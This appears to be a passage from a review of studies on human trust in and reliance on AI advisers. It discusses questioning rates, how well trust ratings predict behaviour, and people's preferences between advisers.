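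The researchers interpret this pattern as growing reliance. However, people's questioning of the AI rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%, so they still questioned it slightly more at the end than at the beginning. Agreement is also a poor measure of lost vigilance if the AI is usually right. It is clearer that a month of practice did not make people's own reasoning in these conversations more independent.

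It is also uncertain how well trust ratings predict everyday behaviour. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of daily users of conversational AI, argues that there is little evidence of how trust affects behaviour in real use. Its findings also cast doubt on the common assumption that trust grows with each success and falls with each failure.

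It is also unclear whether people settle on a favourite adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people at first preferred the adviser that shared only their values to the one that matched only their favoured decision. This preference shrank by 9.7 percentage points, and almost vanished, when they picked advisers for new tasks. Early preferences may therefore be weak, at least when the task changes and people have no results to judge the advisers by.

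A preference based on months of use could be much stronger. If one adviser is better, settling on it ends the early dip and saves time. But someone who stops consulting the other adviser also stops seeing conflicts, which could have warned them that an update had made their favourite worse.
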